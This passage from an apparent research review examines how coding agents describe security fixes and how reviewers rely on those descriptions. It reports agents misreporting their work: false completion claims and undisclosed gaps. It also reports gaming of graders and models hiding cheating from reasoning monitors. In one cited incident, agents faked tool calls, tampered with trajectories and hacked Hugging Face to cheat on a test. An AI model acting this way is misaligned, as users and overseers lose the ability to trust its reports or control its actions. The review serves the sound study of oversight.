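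None of these rates is specific to security changes. The 37.24% figure is probably the best starting point for an agent's final report on ordinary work. It may not apply to a pull request description, which often contains fewer claims about what the agent did.

### Possible causes

The leading explanation for false reports is that training rewards the appearance of success. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing account of it, the model can learn to write convincing accounts. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a related case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learning to predict the output of an agent's tools began adding assurances of success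 to its predictions. This raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate.

This evidence makes the explanation plausible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the rates above. Smyth and colleagues did not test it, and Tang and colleagues offer it only as one possibility. Another possible explanation is that the training tasks were so easy that models always finished them. Doing the work and reporting it done would then have earned the same reward, and the difference between the two would appear only when real tasks became tedious. Better graders would address the first problem, while the second would also require harder training tasks.

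Penalising a model for writing in its reasoning that it intends to cheat can make the cheating harder to detect. Landymore's *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired* reports that when OpenAI researchers did this, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

This result is only indirect evidence about overclaiming, because it concerns a model's reasoning rather than its reports to users. But it does show that training can make what a model writes about its actions differ from what it does. According to Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal so that it can keep monitoring the model's reasoning.

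Letting graders read the agent's trajectory should help, but only if the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected a grader to read their trajectories and experimented with tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

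Subagents are another possible source of false claims. The main agent usually receives a summary of their work and may pass it on without checking it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can do this. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, they required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600.

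| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unread file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects found | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Agents with subagents read more and found more defects, but they were even less likely to disclose any gaps that remained. The drop in disclosure came from the Claude models, since the GPT models already disclosed almost nothing. Overall, delegation still reduced the number of misleading reports. Delegation also can't be the main cause of overclaiming, because Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models never used subagents in the main test and still misled the user in 59% to 96% of their incomplete runs.

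Lost context is the explanation with the weakest support. In a long session, an agent may forget an earlier instruction or lose track of which files it has read. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of all their episodes to lost context, though they could not determine a cause for almost half of the episodes with false reports. It also probably doesn't explain the false reports in the security audit, because the whole codebase took up little of the context window.

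A false report may matter more when one session takes over from another. The new agent often has only the information in the previous report, so a false claim that every endpoint is protected could go unchecked from then on. Yang and colleagues warn about this risk but have not measured how often it happens.

### Whether the problem is shrinking

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic now scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. They give no rates from these cards and don't compare the cards with earlier ones, so we can't tell from their account whether false claims have become less common.

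After the trouble with o3, OpenAI tried to fix the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench, and they were misleading in one way or the other in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The training clearly didn't solve the problem, but we can't tell whether it had any effect, because there was no version of GPT-5.6 without it to compare. Admitting that a task is impossible is also different from admitting that one skipped the tedious part of a possible task.

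Developers' logs provide the only trend over time. Tang and colleagues found that the number of problems of all kinds per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share involving false reports grew. That growth was not statistically significant in code editors or command-line tools when analyzed separately. Much of the overall increase may be due to command-line sessions becoming more common in the data, since false reports make up a larger share of problems in those sessions (26.66%, against 20.36% in editors).

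False reports could be becoming rarer even if they make up a growing share of a shrinking total. The same pattern could also appear if developers check less as they hand over longer tasks, because the data don't include false reports that nobody challenges.

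## Whether the claimed security effect is real

An agent can describe its diff correctly, run every test it reports and still be wrong that it has fixed the vulnerability. The patch may stop the known attack but miss a similar one, break a legitimate use or add a new weakness. Many people may rely on the claim, because users who read in a security advisory that a version is fixed will install it and assume the problem is solved. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, found 448 reviewed advisories on GitHub that link to commits crediting a coding agent. In their larger sample of 469 advisories, more than half concerned flaws of high or critical severity. They did not test whether the fixes worked.

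### Stopping the crash and passing the maintainers' tests

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, Northwestern University, 2026) uses 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. Each bug came with a reproducer, the project's existing tests, and the new tests the maintainers added with their fix. In the comparison of models, the agent received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the reproducer or the new tests. After the agent finished, the researchers ran the reproducer ten times, then the existing tests, then the new ones.

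| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' new tests passed | Patches that stopped the crash but failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 |

Opus 4.7, the newest model tested, stopped the crash in 101 cases, but about a third of those patches failed the maintainers' new tests. The existing tests barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. Opus 4.7 passed them in 106 cases, but in at least 38 of those its patch failed the new tests. A claim that all existing tests pass is therefore weak evidence for a security fix, even when the claim is true.

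In Le and colleagues' results, the pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9 percentage points from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, while the rate of stopping the crash rose by 12.5 points. These figures don't support their conclusion that newer models improve only marginally on the maintainers' tests. Stronger models have come out since, so current agents may do better.

In another of their experiments, on the 62 Go bugs, Sonnet 4.0 stopped the crash in 69.4% of cases without seeing the reproducer and in 95.2% after reading it. Its pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. So when an agent writes in its note that the reproducer no longer works, that is weaker evidence of a good patch if the agent had the reproducer while writing the fix.

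### An honest note for a patch that breaks something

A patch can fail the maintainers' tests even though it closes the security hole. Le and colleagues illustrate this with a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which returns a list of values between two endpoints. PHP did arithmetic on internal type codes to decide whether to treat the two arguments as text. In the call `range(9.9, [])`, PHP wrongly treated a number and an empty array as text and crashed when it tried to read them.

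The maintainers replaced the arithmetic with a direct check of the types. Le and colleagues compare this with a more defensive patch, which checks the types just before the dangerous step and throws an error if either argument isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. However, PHP allows mixed calls such as `range(9.9, '0')` and converts the text to a number. The defensive patch rejects that call, and only the maintainers' new test detects this.

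An agent that had written the defensive patch could honestly submit this note:

> **Fix crash in range() with mixed argument types**
>
> `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP read a non-string value as a string. The function now checks both arguments first and throws a `ValueError` if either is not a string. The reproducer no longer crashes, and the existing test suite passes.

The note is accurate and describes the behaviour that causes the problem. But the only call it mentions is meaningless, so a reviewer would probably assume that only meaningless calls now produce an error. The passing test suite seems to support that assumption. After the next release, working programs that pass a number and a numeric string would start to fail. The agent may not have meant to hide this, since it might not have known that PHP allows such calls.

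The 60.7% therefore doesn't measure what share of the vulnerabilities Opus 4.7 fixed. Maintainers write tests to check that the cause of a vulnerability is gone, that features still work, or that the code follows the project's design. Le and colleagues don't report how many of the 33 patches failed for each reason. A maintainer's test can also be too narrow or incomplete, so passing it doesn't prove that a fix is correct.

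They describe a fix that stops the reproducer from working but breaks part of a feature as "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That would be too strong a claim about every such patch, since blocking a published attack protects users from people who copy it.

Other audits confirm that patches often stop an attack but break a feature. In *CodeMechanic* (2026), a manual audit of 51 patches that had stopped the crash found that 17 broke intended functions. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers flaws in applications that act on a language model's output. One agent tried to make generated database queries safe by blocking dangerous keywords, but its filter also rejected harmless queries containing a name such as "attach". The most common failure in that study was a repair that kept the application working but left it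 open to attack, which accounted for between 27.1% and 44.4% of the failed repairs, depending on the agent.

### Symptoms and second routes

A symptom fix prevents the observed failure without correcting the mistake that caused it. For example, an agent may add a check at the line where the program crashes, even though the bad value comes from another function that also passes it to other code.

In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) looked for such fixes among patches that had passed every automated check. They gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2, 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, with their reproducers and test suites. Codex stopped the original crash and passed the existing tests in 174 cases. The researchers then spent 12 hours per bug generating variants of the crashing input, and 21 of the patches failed on a variant.

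Three security researchers judged each of the remaining 153 patches without knowing which tool had written it. By majority vote, they classed 34 (22.2%) as symptom fixes. Thirteen of these only guarded the place where the crash occurred. For any of the 34, an agent could truthfully report that the patch had withstood the reproducer, the test suite and half a day of automated attacks.

The raters' verdict doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit all 34. Wang and colleagues also point out that human developers often fix symptoms, so the study didn't treat the official patches as the correct answer. A check at the crash site can be a sensible emergency measure, provided the note describes it as one.

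Even a fix aimed at the right cause can leave another route open to attack. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes an example by human developers in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside the intended folder. In 2016, the developers added a check that the file's full path starts with the path of that folder. If the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the check stops `/tmp/x/escape.txt` but allows `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which also starts with `/tmp/x/target`. The developers fixed this flaw in 2025 by including the slash after the folder's name in the comparison. The fix for the reports folder in the earlier path traversal example would have the same flaw if it compared paths without that slash.

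To find out how often agents leave such gaps, the team tested them on 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects. One agent built a working exploit, another patched the program until that exploit failed, and the first then attacked the patched version. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles, the attacking agent found a new exploit for the same vulnerability in 41 runs. The rate ranged from 31% to 47% across four models.

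These rates are an upper limit on how often the attacker found a different route, because the researchers confirmed that each exploit worked but didn't automatically check whether it was more than a variation on the previous one. The rates are also a poor way to rank models, because each model attacked its own patches. GLM 5.2 had the highest rate of successful attacks, but its final patches blocked the most attacks in a separate hidden test.

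Having a working exploit can even lead an agent to write a narrower fix. For one flaw in archive extraction, the agent that had an exploit repaired only the route the exploit used, while an agent that had only a general description of the flaw repaired more routes. People also leave gaps in their fixes. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, Iranmanesh and colleagues found attacks that still worked after the official fix. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix.

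### New weaknesses in security pull requests

A security change can also introduce a new weakness. Rabbi and colleagues ran the scanner Semgrep on the code before and after each of the 675 security-related pull requests they studied and counted the alerts that appeared only afterwards. They found at least one new alert in 104 pull requests (15.4%), and 853 in total.

An alert shows that the code matches a pattern known to be risky. For example, Semgrep may flag a line that builds an operating system command from a variable, which is dangerous if an attacker can control the variable but harmless if the program always sets it to a fixed value. A made-up password in a test can look like a real one left in the code, and old code can look new if the agent moved it to another file. The absence of an alert proves even less, because the team used one scanner with its default rules, and the other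 571 pull requests may contain weaknesses that those rules don't cover.

Some of the flagged changes became part of the projects. The percentages that the team reports for each agent imply the following totals.

| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new alert | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 | 14.4% |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 | 13.2% |
| Still open | 102 | 24 | 23.5% |

Maintainers merged 64% of closed pull requests with a new alert and 61% of those without one. Rabbi and colleagues see the merged pull requests with new alerts as a sign of gaps in review. They may be right, but reviewers could also have recognised some of the alerts as harmless, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

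The total of 853 alerts is a poor guide to how many a typical pull request had. The median among affected pull requests was three, so half of them had at most 156 alerts combined, while one rejected pull request had 109. Fifteen rejected Copilot pull requests together had at least 421, almost half of the total.

Those fifteen rejected Copilot pull requests also distort the ranking of weaknesses. The most common type was an inefficient regular expression, a search pattern that a specially written input can make extremely slow. Of its 306 alerts, 289 came from those pull requests. The team's conclusion that AI systems often write such patterns therefore rests largely on at most fifteen rejected changes by one agent. In the rest of the sample, path traversal was the most common type, with at least 79 alerts, 29 of them in Codex pull requests that maintainers merged.

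The 15.4% is more useful than the number of alerts because one extreme pull request can't distort it. It still doesn't show that agents are worse than people, since the study didn't scan any human-written security changes.

### Right verdict, wrong explanation

Language models often get the cause of a flaw wrong even when they recognise that code is vulnerable. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the vulnerable and patched versions of code from 114 known vulnerabilities. They counted an explanation as wrong if it gave a different cause, pointed to the wrong variable, function or check, or was too general. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) had a wrong explanation. Another model did most of the grading, but it agreed closely with human experts on a sample of 400.

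In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a C function as flawed. The flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, which copies text and here could read past the end of the available data. But the model attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice. An agent that acted on this explanation would probably change the `sprintf` line and leave the flaw in place, even though its note could describe that change accurately.

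Even the strongest models reasoned correctly about both versions of the code in fewer than 30% of the pairs. This is the more worrying result for change notes, because whoever writes the note has to explain both what was wrong with the old code and why the new code is safe.

Most of those models are now old, but newer ones also struggled in a narrower test. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Gemma 4 on 64 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. All the flaws were use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they named the correct type of weakness in only 3% to 16% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as earlier vulnerabilities, in 44% of its answers, and 61%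 of those claims were wrong.

In a larger test, the same team had six models record their reasoning step by step in a fixed format, which a program checked against the code. Errors were about as common in the reasoning for correct verdicts as for incorrect ones. For instance, the recorded reasoning conflicted with the conclusion in 64% of the correct cases and 59% of the incorrect ones. Some of these errors may come from models filling in the format badly, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a correct verdict as support for its explanation.

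A wrong label can also mislead a reviewer. *VulReaD* (2026) describes a model that correctly flagged a memory leak (CWE-401) but classified it as CWE-763, the release of an invalid pointer. A reviewer who trusted the number would look for memory that the program releases wrongly, when the problem is memory that it never releases. Rooijendijk and colleagues cite research that found some security claims by agents matched no actual vulnerability.

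These error rates probably overstate the problem for coding agents. The models in both studies judged code extracts they couldn't run, whereas an agent can search the whole repository and run a reproducer. In Leith's study of everyday programming, about 89% of the diagnoses were accurate. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents give the right cause in their notes on security fixes.

### Risks the agent could have mentioned

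Agents can often recognise weaknesses in their own code when asked to review it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), every agent tested copied weaknesses from a project's existing code into new code, and warnings against copying bugs did not eliminate the problem. The agents later reviewed the new code and, in 69.9% of reviews on average, identified the weaknesses they had introduced. The experiment did not test change notes, but it suggests that many agents could warn about a weakness if they reviewed their work before writing the note.

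Agents are also likely to leave side effects out of their explanations. Raters in Wang and colleagues' study found edits unrelated to the flaw in 33 of Codex's 153 patches (21.6%). Such edits were about as common in good fixes as in symptom fixes, so a reviewer can't assume that a sound fix contains nothing else. The raters examined the code and did not record whether Codex had mentioned these edits.

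No one seems to have measured how often agents disclose a remaining attack route or a broken feature. The closest evidence comes from the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, in which agents admitted a gap in only about a fifth of the incomplete runs. Disclosure is harder for a security fix because an agent has to find a second attack route before it can report it, whereas it can report an unread file just by keeping track of its own work.

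## How reviewers use descriptions written by agents

An incomplete note does harm only when somebody relies on it. Before reading any code, a reviewer can learn from a note what the change is for, where to look first, how deeply to review, and what the author has already tested. For example, a reviewer who reads the word "all" in the inadequate path traversal note has no reason to look beyond the download endpoint.

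### Two readers of the same note

The developer who runs an agent is usually the first person to read its account of the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 such developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned the work with it and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it run, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative.

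Several reviewers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and judged the output by how good the plan seemed. Some also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Both shortcuts are risky for a security fix. An agent writes its plan before it does the work, so reviewers can't tell from the plan whether the agent later skipped a step, and many patches that pass every existing test are still wrong.

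How much developers read depended on what was at stake. One read every line of code that other teams relied on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several complained that they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. These are self-reports from heavy users, so they don't show how common each habit is.

The second reader is a colleague or maintainer who didn't see the agent at work. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, studied these reviewers at a large multinational software company where AI tools are widely available. They interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review loads. In July and August 2026, they then emailed a survey to a random sample of 28,130 people who had recently commented on code, and analysed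 responses from 2,590 of them, about 9%.

Most respondents (71%) agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More than half (56%) spent more effort checking that a pull request solved the right problem. Reviewers who focus on intent depend more on the description, because the diff doesn't show what the author meant the code to do. They can also miss security flaws, which may be very small even when the intent is sound. For example, the first plexus-utils fix had the right purpose and a sensible design but was missing one slash.

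Reviewers also consider who wrote a change when deciding how closely to read it. Interviewees used to rely on the author's seniority, expertise and past work. These cues fail when reviewers don't know how closely the author looked at the agent's code, and one interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's work. Some found it useful to know whether AI had written the code. One checks every condition in human-written code, and another asks whether a fully AI-written change should exist at all. Others said that labeling code as AI-written was hard or didn't help them.

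In the survey, 36% of respondents had used or seen the practice of giving reviewers more context about the author's intent, and 26% placed it among the two most helpful strategies. Only self-review before submission ranked higher, at 27%. Fewer respondents (18%) had used or seen the practice of telling reviewers how the author made the change, including any use of AI, and 10% placed it in their top two.

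### Better descriptions from authors who understand less

In Newman and colleagues' survey, far more people said that descriptions lacking needed context had become less common than said the opposite. Yet more people also reported spending extra time on poorly explained changes, which seems to contradict the first finding.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI-assisted authoring | Less often |
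|---|---|---|---|
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Extra time spent understanding poorly explained changes | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| Author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Review lacked the author's reasoning | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| No evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| Code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
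| Review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |

The differences for the author's reasoning and for evidence of testing were not statistically significant. Newman and colleagues say in their discussion that problems with testing have lessened, but these figures do not support that.

This is most likely because the questions measure different things. The first is about the text, which a language model can easily supply for every pull request. One interviewee suggested that AI had increased the number of pull requests with any description. The third question is about a person. In the past, a description with plenty of context usually came from someone who knew that context, and a reviewer who was still confused could ask them. Now the author may not know the answer. One interviewee who asked authors about their choices was told, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

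The content of the descriptions may also be part of the problem. Interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions often left out why the author was making the change. A reviewer who remembers empty descriptions can be satisfied with a long account of what the code does and still have to work out the reason for the change.

More pull requests could produce the same pattern without any change in how well reviewers understand them. Suppose a reviewer used to receive 20 pull requests a month, 8 of them poorly explained, and now receives 40, 12 of them poorly explained. The share has fallen from 40% to 30%, but the reviewer has 4 more to puzzle over each month. "More often" could refer to the share or the number. Larger changes would add to the effort because they need more explanation.

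The survey can't separate these explanations. Between 242 and 317 of the 2,590 people surveyed answered each before-and-after question, and each person saw a random half of the question groups. The people who reported better descriptions may therefore not be the ones who reported spending extra time. Respondents were also comparing the present with their memory of work before AI. Still, volume alone doesn't easily explain why almost half of respondents now more often meet authors who can't justify a change.

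Security reviewers can therefore no longer treat a well-written note as good evidence that somebody understands the fix. They can easily find out by asking the author a question. In the path traversal example, a reviewer could ask why the `/logo` endpoint is safe. An author who understands the change can answer at once, instead of passing the question to the agent and returning with more generated text.

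### When another model reads the note

Many reviewers now have AI explain the change to them. Of the 996 people who answered the question, 79% had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. Interviewees asked for summaries, line-by-line walkthroughs or answers to specific questions. They did this especially when the code was unfamiliar or the change was large, which is also when a reviewer is least able to notice a wrong answer.

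A second model can catch mistakes in an agent's description, but it can also repeat them. If the model reads the description together with the diff, its summary may repeat the description's claim that every endpoint is protected. The reviewer then sees the claim twice and may take the repetition as confirmation.

Among respondents, 78% said AI improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it made quality worse, while 68% reported faster reviews and 11% slower. However, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Newman and colleagues found helpful strategies for the other severe problems with AI review but none for overreliance. They also cite research suggesting that reviewers may become worse at finding defects independently when a tool directs their attention.

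People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't, though the correlation was weak (0.16) and overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI.

### Which descriptions go with acceptance

In the 80,000 older pull requests that Pirouzkhah and colleagues studied, the description element most clearly linked to acceptance was a statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted. Only 16.2% of pull requests included one. The researchers report that these were 64% to 72% more likely to be merged, but those figures are increases in the odds of merging (the number merged divided by the number not merged), not in the probability. They also don't match the model coefficients printed beside them, which imply that the odds increase by only 39% to 55%. If maintainers normally merge 80% of pull requests, that smaller increase in odds would raise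 the share to about 85% or 86%.

Pull requests that asked for specific feedback also took longer to close and received more comments, so the request may have led reviewers to engage more. An agent could use this in a security note by directing the reviewer to the most likely gap, for example by asking them to check whether any other endpoint builds its paths in the same way.

The six elements in the statistical model explained 0.6% of the variation in merge decisions on their own, and the model explained 23.4% once it allowed for differences between projects. The project therefore predicts whether a pull request is merged far better than the contents of its description do.

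*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared the description styles of the five agents in the curated AIDev data. The merge rates below are shares of all pull requests, including those still open.

| Agent | Description style | Merged | Median hours until closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Short, with many headings and lists for its length | 82.6% | 0.02 |
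| Cursor | Mostly plain text, with the most polite phrases | 65.2% | 0.90 |
| Claude Code | Long, with more emojis than the others | 59.0% | 1.95 |
| Devin | Few headings or lists, with a standard title format | 53.8% | 8.91 |
| Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | 43.0% | 13.0 |

Watanabe and colleagues report that pull requests with more structured descriptions tend to get faster responses and be completed sooner, and suggest that clear organisation may help reviewers. The evidence for this is thin. Only Codex used headings and lists frequently, so the result largely compares Codex with the other agents, and Codex also made smaller changes. Short descriptions also tend to score higher on structure, because the measure counts headings per 1,000 characters. A 300-character description with two headings scores 6.7, while a 3,000-character description with ten headings scores 3.3. Among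 pull requests that received a comment, the choice of agent explained less than 2% of the variation in how quickly the first comment arrived.

Reviewers' tone was an equally poor predictor of their decisions. Cursor received the largest share of negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate. Copilot received the most comments per pull request but had the lowest merge rate. Watanabe and colleagues note that negative comments are often about presentation and aren't rejections of the code.

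### Length as a warning sign

Siddiq and colleagues tried to use only the title and description of a security-related pull request to predict whether maintainers would reject it. Maintainers had rejected 435 of the 1,130 closed pull requests in the sample. Rejected pull requests had slightly longer titles (a mean of 59.8 characters against 52.7) and changed more lines (2,720 against 1,873). Security words in the title made almost no difference.

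They conclude that complexity and verbosity matter more than security content. The data fit that conclusion, but there is a simpler explanation: a long description may mainly indicate which agent wrote it and what kind of task it had. Maintainers merged about 86% of the security pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions, a far higher share than of those with long descriptions. Codex, whose descriptions are by far the shortest, has roughly the same 86% merge rate, while the rates for Copilot and Devin are close to 50%. These results therefore don't justify cutting a security note down to two sentences.

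The predictions were poor. Always guessing "merged" would have been right in 61.7% of test cases. Two models that used simple features such as length and agent reached 58% and 61%, and the best text classifier reached 71%. Another text model found 85% of the rejections, but almost half of its warnings were false alarms. The wording helps somewhat to predict the outcome, though this may be partly because each agent has a recognisable style.

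The same study found no sign that presenting a change as security work affected acceptance. Merge rates were between 62.5% and 63.5% in all four groups, whether or not the stated purpose and the actual changes concerned security. But the groups add up to 2,250 pull requests and the sample contained only 1,293, so this result needs clarification.

### Good messages with lower acceptance

Rabbi and colleagues found that 70.4% of the 2,823 commit messages in their security sample said both what had changed and why. Of these messages, 45.6% belonged to pull requests that maintainers merged, compared with 58.0% of the rest. Taken at face value, this suggests that explaining a change makes it less likely to be merged.

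| Agent | Messages with what and why | Share in merged pull requests | Other messages | Share in merged pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 188 | 59.6% | 83 | 60.2% |
| Copilot | 911 | 45.6% | 364 | 48.1% |
| Cursor | 95 | 47.4% | 45 | 44.4% |
| Devin | 723 | 36.9% | 187 | 54.0% |
| Codex | 71 | 95.8% | 156 | 88.5% |
| All | 1,988 | 45.6% | 835 | 58.0% |

About half of the 12.3-percentage-point gap in acceptance between less informative and fuller messages comes from the mix of agents. Codex wrote 19% of the less informative messages but only 4% of the fuller ones, and maintainers merge nearly everything it submits. If both groups had the same mix of agents as the whole sample, acceptance would be 48.2% for the fuller messages and 54.2% for the others, a gap of 6 points.

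Devin accounts for about 5.5 of those 6 points. For the other four agents, the differences are small and go in both directions, so there is no general penalty for good messages. Excluding pull requests that were still open widens both gaps, to about 18 points before the adjustment and 11 after it, but Devin again accounts for most of the adjusted gap.

Devin's result may have little to do with how people read its messages. The table counts messages, so a pull request with ten commits counts ten times as much as a pull request with one. Devin's 76 rejected pull requests contained 467 messages, about six each. Nearly a third of those pull requests were closed for inactivity, often by a bot. A few long, carefully documented pull requests that nobody reviewed could produce much of the gap.

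Message quality also had little connection with how quickly pull requests closed. Those with fuller messages closed after a median of 0.90 days, against 1.48 for the others, but the means were almost equal. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that quality has a limited effect on review, which is fair if "quality" means whether a message explains what changed and why, not whether that explanation is accurate.

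The researchers sorted the recorded reasons for 219 rejections into 14 categories, none of which concerns an unclear or misleading description. Nobody gave a reason in 38.8% of the cases, and only 1.8% expressed distrust of AI-written code. Security pull requests that changed test files had about half the odds of being merged as those that didn't, even after the analysis adjusted for the number of lines added. Rabbi and colleagues suspect that agents' tests may be unconvincing, though harder tasks may also be more likely to need tests.

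The history of the account and the project predicted acceptance much better. Maintainers were far more likely to merge a security change if the account's earlier pull requests had been merged, or if the project merged most of the pull requests it received. This fits the interviews, in which reviewers said they used the author's past work to decide how closely to review a change.

### Decisions without a word

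*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) examined 7,191 agent pull requests to popular Python projects and found that 5,015 of them (69.8%) had no comments. Codex wrote 4,557 of the 4,762 that people had closed, and maintainers merged 95.7% of those.

With no comments to read, Hasan and colleagues looked in the code for reasons why pull requests were accepted or rejected. They measured the code's complexity, quality problems and Semgrep alerts before and after each change, and concluded that none of these could explain the decisions. The one modest difference was among Codex's silent pull requests, where 46.6% of the rejected ones increased the number of quality problems, compared with 29.8% of the accepted ones. A person or an automatic check may have noticed the added problems.

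The number of Semgrep alerts stayed the same in 98.5% of cases, though that includes any change that removed one alert and added another.

Someone may have read the code even if they left no review comments. Watanabe and colleagues found that the median Codex pull request was closed 0.02 hours (72 seconds) after it was opened, which is too short for a careful review of most changes. But the developer who ran the agent may have read the whole diff before opening the pull request. Pirouzkhah and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding pull requests that contributors reviewed themselves, while the AIDev studies above included them. A merge in the AIDev studies can therefore mean that an independent maintainer was convinced, or that a developer accepted their own agent's work.

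A long wait is equally weak evidence of attention, since the pull request may have sat unopened. Comments are somewhat better evidence. Siddiq and colleagues found that security pull requests received an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0 for others, and that reviewers asked for changes more often. But Copilot's pull requests receive the most comments of any agent's and make up a large part of the security sample, which probably explains some of the difference. Bots also write many comments. They produced 55% of the comments and reviews that Watanabe and colleagues collected. After removing these and the entries without text, the team found reviewer comments on only 22% of the pull requests. That filter would also have excluded reviewers who studied the diff carefully and approved it without writing anything.

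Researchers can ask reviewers directly how much they read, but reviewers may not remember or admit how little it was. More than a third of Newman and colleagues' respondents said that at least half the time their review was less thorough than they wanted, and one interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". Neither statement shows whether the reviewer of a particular fix read the diff, only the note, or neither.

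Recordings of reviewers' screens or eye movements could show whether reviewers move from a sentence in the agent's description to the matching lines of code, and whether they open files that the description doesn't mention. But a reviewer can look at a line without understanding it. A more demanding test is to plant a vulnerability in the code, vary the information about it in the description, and count how many reviewers find it.

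## How reassuring text affects the search for vulnerabilities

False assurance is confidence in a change that comes from its note and goes beyond the evidence. The word "all" in the inadequate note on path traversal can create it. A reviewer who expects a complete fix has little reason to search the rest of the application, especially when searching would take much longer than approving the change.

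Skipping that search isn't necessarily lazy. Suppose it takes half an hour, and a missed vulnerability would cost the project 100 hours of emergency work. If the reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance of finding one, the search saves two hours on average and is worth doing. If a confident note lowers that estimate to 0.2%, the search saves only 12 minutes. In general, checking pays when

p × L > c

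where p is the estimated chance that the check finds a flaw, L is the loss this would prevent and c is the cost of checking. A note creates false assurance when it lowers the reviewer's estimate of p but the real chance stays the same.

A note can also help by lowering c. The good note for the path traversal fix names the two other endpoints, so a reviewer can open both in a few minutes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) supports this kind of reasoning. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How often they accepted wrong answers depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations helped when they made the answer easier to check. Fok and Weld (2023) argue similarly, in *In Search of Verifiability*,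 that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer.

A maze solution is easy to check, though. Anyone can trace a proposed path and see whether it hits a wall, but a missing permission check leaves nothing in the diff to trace.

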